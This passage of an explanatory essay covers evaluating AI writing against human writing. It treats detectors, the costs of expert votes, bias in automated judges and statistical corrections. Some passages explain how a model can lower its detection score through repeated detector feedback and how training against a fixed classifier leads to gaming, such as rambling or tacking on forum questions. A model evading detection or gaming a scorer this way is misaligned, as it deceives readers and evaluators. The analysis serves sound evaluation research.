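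A classifier with an AUC far below 0.5 can still tell the texts apart, but it gets the labels backwards. If its AUC is 0.2, the human text gets the higher machine score in 80% of pairs. Anyone who noticed this could reverse the scores and have a detector with an AUC of 0.8. NIST counts a low AUC as a success for the generator because it has fooled that particular classifier, though the same generator could fail against another one.

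NIST also asks the classifiers to predict what share of the public would believe a text's main message. This prediction does not measure quality, since a false story can be very believable. Some prompts are meant to produce misleading stories so that developers can train better detectors on them.

A classifier can fail on new text even when nobody is trying to fool it. Gao and colleagues trained a ranker to tell the real reply to a message from a random reply from elsewhere on Reddit, and it chose correctly 84% of the time. When the alternative was a machine-written reply, it chose the human one only 41% of the time, which is worse than chance. It had learned to rank replies by how well they fitted the subject, and the machine-written replies also fitted. After the researchers added machine-written replies to its training, it reached 88%. Detectors have a similar weakness, and 19 of the 26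 that Wang and colleagues tested lost accuracy when only the prompt changed.

Deliberate attempts to evade a detector make it miss more machine-written text, and they don't require much skill. Suppose a detector misses 5% of a model's drafts at random. If someone generates 20 drafts, there is a 64% chance that at least one gets through (1 − 0.95²⁰). In practice, the chance may be lower because drafts from one model resemble one another, but a model that receives its score after each draft can also use it to make the next one harder to detect. Maier and colleagues found that a current language model could lower its detection score considerably when given repeated feedback from a fixed detector.

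In *Adversarial Evaluation of Dialogue Models*, Kannan and Vinyals (2017) trained a classifier to tell people's email replies from those of the model behind Gmail's suggested replies. Unlike most detectors, it took the original message into account. It was right 62.5% of the time and correctly picked up two known weaknesses of the model, which wrote replies that were too short and used "Thank you" too often. But it relied so heavily on length that it favoured longer replies even when they made no sense, so a model trained to score well on it could have learned to ramble.

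Kannan and Vinyals warned that a classifier trained once on a large collection would probably do badly on new systems, and that researchers would end up exploiting its weaknesses. They also had no evidence that a model that fooled their classifier would please people more.

The shortcuts in a fixed classifier shape what a model learns from it. A model trained against a quality filter can raise its score by giving weak content the tone of an encyclopedia. Against DialogRPT's ranker for the number of replies, it can ask the whole forum a question. "Can anyone recommend a nice review paper?" scored 0.69 on that ranker, while a sincere compliment scored 0.05. A sourdough reply that ended with "Does anyone else's starter smell like this?" might also score well, although the question doesn't help the baker.

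Retraining the classifier each round closes some of these loopholes but makes its scores from different rounds incomparable. A simpler precaution is to keep the classifier used in training out of the final test. If the model's score improves on that classifier but not on an independent one, the model has probably learned a trick that works only on the first. An independent classifier can confirm only that the text has become harder to detect, so raters still have to judge whether it has become better.

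## What does the method cost, and can a cheaper judge stand in?

A blind comparison costs more than scoring replies with a classifier, which is almost free. Someone has to write the human replies, and raters have to read two replies for every vote. Researchers also pay to find suitable raters, and for the attention checks and repeated pairs that show whether the votes are reliable.

### What GDPval's votes are worth

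Patwardhan and colleagues valued the average human reply in GDPval at $361. An expert's first review of a task took 109 minutes on average and was worth $86, or about $47 an hour. These dollar values are based on median US wages, and the researchers think their highly experienced experts would cost more on the open market.

Nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks, at slightly over an hour each, come to about 2,000 expert hours per model:

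| Item | Calculation | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Human replies | 220 × $361 | $79,000 |
| GPT-5's replies, three per task | 660 × $0.76 | $500 |
| Votes on one model | 1,980 hours × $47 | $94,000 |

These are estimates of what the work is worth, and OpenAI's actual bill may have been quite different. They also leave out quality control and recruitment. Each task went through an average of five human reviews, and fewer than one applicant in ten got to write tasks.

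Ranking several replies at once saves time because the expert reads the request, the files and the human reply only once. Suppose the request and files take 20 minutes to read and each reply takes another 20. Comparing four model replies with the human reply in separate pairs would take four hours, while ranking all five together would take two. GDPval's experts could rank more than two replies at a time, so the average of just over an hour may already include some of this saving.

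Researchers can also reuse the human replies for every model they test. At the same rate, votes on all seven models in the 2025 study would cost about $656,000, while the human replies would still cost $79,000. This affects how many votes to collect on each prompt. With a fixed number of votes it is best to spread them over as many prompts as possible, but every new prompt needs a new human reply. If r is the correlation between votes on the same prompt, the cheapest way to reach a given precision is:

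best number of votes per prompt = √((1 − r) / r × cost of a human reply / cost of a vote)

If r is 0.3, as assumed earlier, the best number of votes per task is about four for a single model. With seven models, adding one vote per model costs seven times as much, so the best number falls to between one and two per model. Two votes per model on 378 tasks would be about as precise as GDPval's nine on 220, and would cost $387,000 instead of $736,000. OpenAI had enough tasks to do this, since its full collection has 1,320.

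The cost also recurs with every new model. *EuroExec* (2026), which tests models on decisions that European executives face, notes that an organisation gradually loses access to the experts who took part, and that a new group would give somewhat different scores. Comparing a new model fairly with the old ones may therefore mean repeating the whole study.

### Shorter replies, smaller bills

Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, used the same kind of literary imitations as the study of copyrighted books and paid writers the same $75 per excerpt. Judges received $75 for every ten pairs, choosing the better-written excerpt in each and giving reasons. Three experts and five lay readers judged each of 240 pairs, for a total of 1,920 votes, almost as many as GDPval collected on one model. The votes cost $14,400, at $7.50 each, and the 150 human excerpts cost $11,250.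 If a judge needed ten minutes per pair, the pay was $45 an hour, close to the GDPval estimate. The votes were cheaper than GDPval's mainly because the texts were short.

Forum replies are cheaper still. If a rater takes 40 seconds to compare the two sourdough replies and earns $15 an hour, each vote costs 17 cents, and the 783 independent votes needed to detect a 55% win rate cost about $130. If one pair in ten is an attention check and another one in ten is a repeat, the cost rises to $163. But independent votes require 783 different questions, and commissioning a five-minute human answer to each at the same wage would cost $979. This expense explains the appeal of copying human replies from a forum.

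### Crowd workers and volunteers

Crowd workers usually cost less than experts, though Chakrabarty and Dhillon give a single rate of pay for both. Whether crowd workers can replace experts depends on what the raters have to notice. The trained writers preferred human excerpts to those of prompted models, while lay readers preferred the models' excerpts. Their reasons help explain the split, since lay readers mostly praised flow, organisation and clarity, while experts wrote about narrative voice, the characters' inner lives and devices such as imagery.

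In medicine and translation, too, patients and untrained readers miss errors that doctors and translators catch. Using untrained judges instead of experts is less risky for everyday advice, and may even be better if the aim is to find out what ordinary readers like.

Volunteers cost nothing per vote. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) analyses about 55,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, far more than most researchers could buy. But volunteers choose whether to take part and, on Chatbot Arena, what to ask. People who visit a website for comparing chatbots probably use chatbots more than most people do, so they may be better at recognising machine-written text.

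A live arena is also hard to run when one of the writers is human, because visitors expect two answers within seconds of typing a question, and a person can't write that fast. Researchers would have to show visitors old questions that people had already answered, and visitors have less reason to care about those than about their own.

In *LitReview Arena*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept the arena format but, instead of letting anyone judge, recruited 105 people with experience writing AI papers and gave them drafts of literature reviews on topics they knew. This makes the judges experts again, but researchers again have to find them.

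### A judge for less than two cents

The cheapest substitute is an automated judge, a language model that reads both replies and picks one. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports prices of about $0.001 per judgment for one model and $0.015 for another. At those prices, 1,980 votes would cost about $2 to $30. GDPval's long files would cost more to process, but far less than $94,000.

GDPval's automated judge agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, compared with 70.8% among the experts themselves. The judge couldn't reliably handle 12 of the 220 tasks, for reasons such as having no internet access and being able to run only one programming language. On the rest, the five-point gap seems acceptable given the large saving.

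But the two percentages don't measure the same kind of disagreement. If two experts come at random from the same pool, neither is more likely than the other to favour the machine, so their disagreements cancel out on average. An automated judge's disagreements with experts may all go the same way. Here are two invented judges on 100 pairs, of which experts give the machine 50:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
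|---|---|---|
| Experts and judge choose the machine | 33 | 50 |
| Experts and judge choose the human | 33 | 16 |
| Only the experts choose the machine | 17 | 0 |
| Only the judge chooses the machine | 17 | 34 |
| Agreement with experts | 66% | 66% |
| Machine's win rate according to the judge | 50% | 84% |

Both judges agree with the experts equally often, but Judge B gives one side a large win where the experts found the two sides about even. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) show in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that the error in a judge's win rate can be as large as its share of disagreements with the experts, which here is 34 percentage points.

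Even an accurate judge can rank a worse model above a better one. Suppose a judge answers 84 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and researchers use its answers as the key. One model gets the same 84 right plus six more, but repeats the judge's mistakes on the other ten, so it scores 94. A better model gets 95 right, including the same 84, and repeats only five mistakes, so it scores 89. A perfect model would score 84. Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal always happens when the models get everything right that the judge does, and more. Real models' correct answers overlap less neatly with the judge's, but the example shows why a judge may have trouble ranking models better than itself.

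GDPval's judge, a version of GPT-5, agreed less with experts when it judged the work of OpenAI's stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to evidence that models favour their own replies. But agreement also tends to fall as models improve, because their work is harder to tell from the human's. The agreement rates alone don't show which side the judge favoured.

### Do automated judges prefer machine writing?

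A judge's general bias toward machine-written text does little harm when it compares two models, because both replies benefit, but when one reply is human-written, the full bias counts against that reply.

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, measured this with descriptions of 109 products, abstracts of 100 scientific papers and plot summaries of 250 films. Each item had a human text and a machine text, and five language models chose which item to recommend. People made the same choices without knowing who had written what. This table shows how often each group chose the item that GPT-4 had described:

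| Texts | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% |
| Paper abstracts | 61% | 78% |
| Film summaries | 58% | 70% |

People also preferred GPT-4's abstracts and film summaries, so some of the models' preference may reflect better writing. Laurito and colleagues therefore count as bias only the amount by which the models' preference for machine-written text exceeds people's. For product descriptions this gap is 53 percentage points, with people clearly preferring the human-written text and models clearly preferring the machine-written text. The human figures are rough because only 13 research assistants took part, about six for each kind of text. With film summaries by the older GPT-3.5, people and models chose the machine's text almost equally often (57% and 56%).

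Using a judge from a different company than the model under test would have helped very little, according to Żatuchin's (2026) reanalysis of the same data in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*. Each of the five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time. On average, a model chose its own texts only 1.9 points more often than expected, with an interval from −0.8 to 4.6. All five models are from 2024 or earlier, and Żatuchin cites newer work in which judges did favour models from their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 points in one study. Changing the judge may remove this family preference, but not the preference for model-written text that the models share.

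Order also strongly affects some of these judges. In the runs that recorded it, position alone decided a median of 40% of the items. Laurito and colleagues showed every pair in both orders, so votes decided by position pull the win rate towards 50%, as careless votes do, and can hide part of the bias.

Newer judges have the same problem. Zhao and colleagues asked experts which draft of a literature review they would rather start from, and AI systems won 208 of 904 decided comparisons with human drafts (23.0%). When the model Qwen3-235B judged a sample of the comparisons, it gave GPT-5.2 a rating of 2,490 and the human drafts 310, which implies that GPT-5.2 would almost never lose to a person. The experts' choices gave the human drafts a rating of 1,669 and GPT-5.2 a rating of 1,449.

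Qwen ranked the nine AI systems in the same order as the experts, except that two pairs of neighbours swapped places. But it ranked the human drafts eighth out of ten, while the experts ranked them first. A test using only machine-written drafts would have missed this error and made the judge look reliable.

A second automated judge wouldn't have exposed the mistake, because Qwen agreed with DeepSeek-V3.2 on 74.7% of the overall choices but with the experts on only 60.6%. The experts agreed with one another on 86.1%, so their standard wasn't arbitrary.

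It is less clear what the judges like about machine text. *Judging the Judges* found that four of five judges favoured text with headings, lists and bold type more than human readers did, though it tested only 30 pairs. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) reports that judges preferred machine-written summaries even when a smaller model had written them, and that the preference was stronger when the human and machine summaries shared less wording. This suggests that the judges are responding to something in the style itself.

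The preference isn't universal. In the Queneau experiment, language models that weren't shown names chose GPT-4's version less often than people did. Researchers therefore can't correct for bias by subtracting a standard amount, and have to measure it on their own texts.

A judge's agreement with experts on pairs of machine-written texts, even if measured precisely, would reveal little about how the judge treats human writing. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), a judge matched individual experts' choices between machine-written research reports 68% of the time, more often than the experts matched one another. With only ten pairs, the uncertainty interval runs from 54% to 80%.

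Zhao and colleagues tried to teach the judge the experts' standards by showing it earlier votes on similar drafts and points from human-written reviews. They report that the correlation between its ranking and the experts' rose from 0.467 to 0.792, though the full set of published ratings gives a starting value of about 0.64. But a judge that put the human drafts sixth and ranked everything else in the same order as the experts would score 0.82, so a judge with a high correlation can still be biased against human writers.

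### Correcting many automated votes with a few human ones

Statisticians have a more direct remedy, called prediction-powered inference. An automated judge votes on a large number of pairs. Raters vote on a small random sample, and the judge votes on that sample too. The difference between them on the sample is an estimate of the judge's bias, which the researchers then remove from its result on the other pairs:

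corrected win rate = judge's win rate on the other pairs + (raters' win rate − judge's win rate on the sample)

Suppose the judge gives the machine 60% of 10,000 pairs. On a further 400 pairs, raters and judge vote as follows:

| | Judge chooses the machine | Judge chooses the human |
|---|---|---|
| Raters choose the machine | 162 | 30 |
| Raters choose the human | 82 | 126 |

The raters pick the machine's reply in 192 of the 400 pairs, or 48%, and the judge picks it in 244, or 61%. The judge's figure is 13 points too high, so the corrected win rate is 60 − 13 = 47%.

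The correction removes the bias, but the estimate of the bias is uncertain. Raters and the judge disagree on 28% of the sample, and the corrected win rate has a margin of error of 5.1 points. The 400 human votes alone have a margin of 4.9 points, so ignoring the judge would have given a slightly more precise estimate.

They can avoid this by mixing the two estimates:

weighted win rate = λ × corrected win rate + (1 − λ) × raters' win rate

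best λ = covariance of raters' and judge's votes / ((1 + n/N) × variance of the judge's votes)

Here n is the number of pairs with human votes, N is the number with only the judge's vote, and each vote counts as 1 for the machine and 0 for the human. The covariance measures how far the two sets of votes rise and fall together. If they are unrelated, λ is zero and the judge has no influence. In the example, λ is 0.45:

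| Method | Win rate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 60% | 1.0 point |
| Raters alone | 48% | 4.9 points |
| Full correction | 47% | 5.1 points |
| Weighted correction | 47.5% | 4.4 points |

The judge's own result has by far the smallest margin of error, but it is the only one that's badly wrong. The weighted result is as precise as a result from about 500 human votes, so the 10,000 automated votes added roughly as much precision as 100 human votes would have.

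The pairs that raters judge have to be a random sample of all the pairs. If raters see only short replies because those are cheaper to judge, the correction will be right for short replies but may be wrong for long ones.

### How many human votes can a judge save?

Dorner and colleagues proved that no unbiased method can do better than the weighted correction if it uses only random samples of yes-or-no votes like these. Even with unlimited automated votes, there is a ceiling:

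equivalent number of human votes = human votes / (1 − ρ²)

ρ is the correlation between the raters' votes and the judge's. In the example it is 0.46, so adding the judge's votes to 400 human votes can never give more precision than about 508 human votes alone, however many pairs the judge evaluates.

Dorner and colleagues' main result concerns judges that are no better than the model they judge, a common situation when a new model comes out. In that case ρ² can't be more than one half, so the judge can at best halve the number of human votes needed, for example from 1,000 to 500. The researchers also tested GPT-4 as a judge on MT-Bench, a set of expert choices between chatbots' replies. The potential reduction came close to half for some models but never reached it.

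A judge counts as "no better" than the model if it agrees with the raters at least 50% of the time but no more often than the model wins. When the model's win rate is near 50%, this condition usually fails because most judges agree with the raters more often than that. The ceiling still applies, because at a 50% win rate a judge must agree with the raters at least 83% of the time to save half the human votes, and GDPval's experts didn't agree with one another that often.

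Existing judges save far fewer human votes. If the errors of GDPval's judge were evenly split between the two sides, its 66% agreement would reduce the number of votes needed by about 10%. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, the newer GPT-5.2 matched 68.34% of 39,716 votes from Chatbot Arena, which would reduce the number needed by about 13% under the same assumption. Wald's method of stopping a test as soon as the votes are clear can save more.

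The correction also can't make an estimate from a very small sample precise. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) tests such methods on three pairs of models, using human votes on a random 10% of the comparisons, or 41 to 49 per pair. On their own, 49 votes give a margin of error of 14 points. Even a judge that doubled the effective number of votes would leave a margin of 10 points.

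According to Dorner and colleagues, a judge can save more than half the votes when judging is much easier than doing the task, when researchers have enough data to train a specialised judge, or when the model under test is weak. Choosing the human sample more carefully, for instance by sampling easy and hard prompts separately, might save somewhat more, but in their tests of strong models a judge still rarely more than doubled the value of the human votes.

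The same mathematics applies to crowd workers. Researchers could collect thousands of cheap lay votes on the literary excerpts and correct them with a few hundred expert votes, but the saving would again depend on how closely the two groups' votes correlated.

Automated votes also don't reduce the cost of the human replies. For one GDPval model, needing 10% fewer human votes would save about $9,400 of the estimated $174,000.
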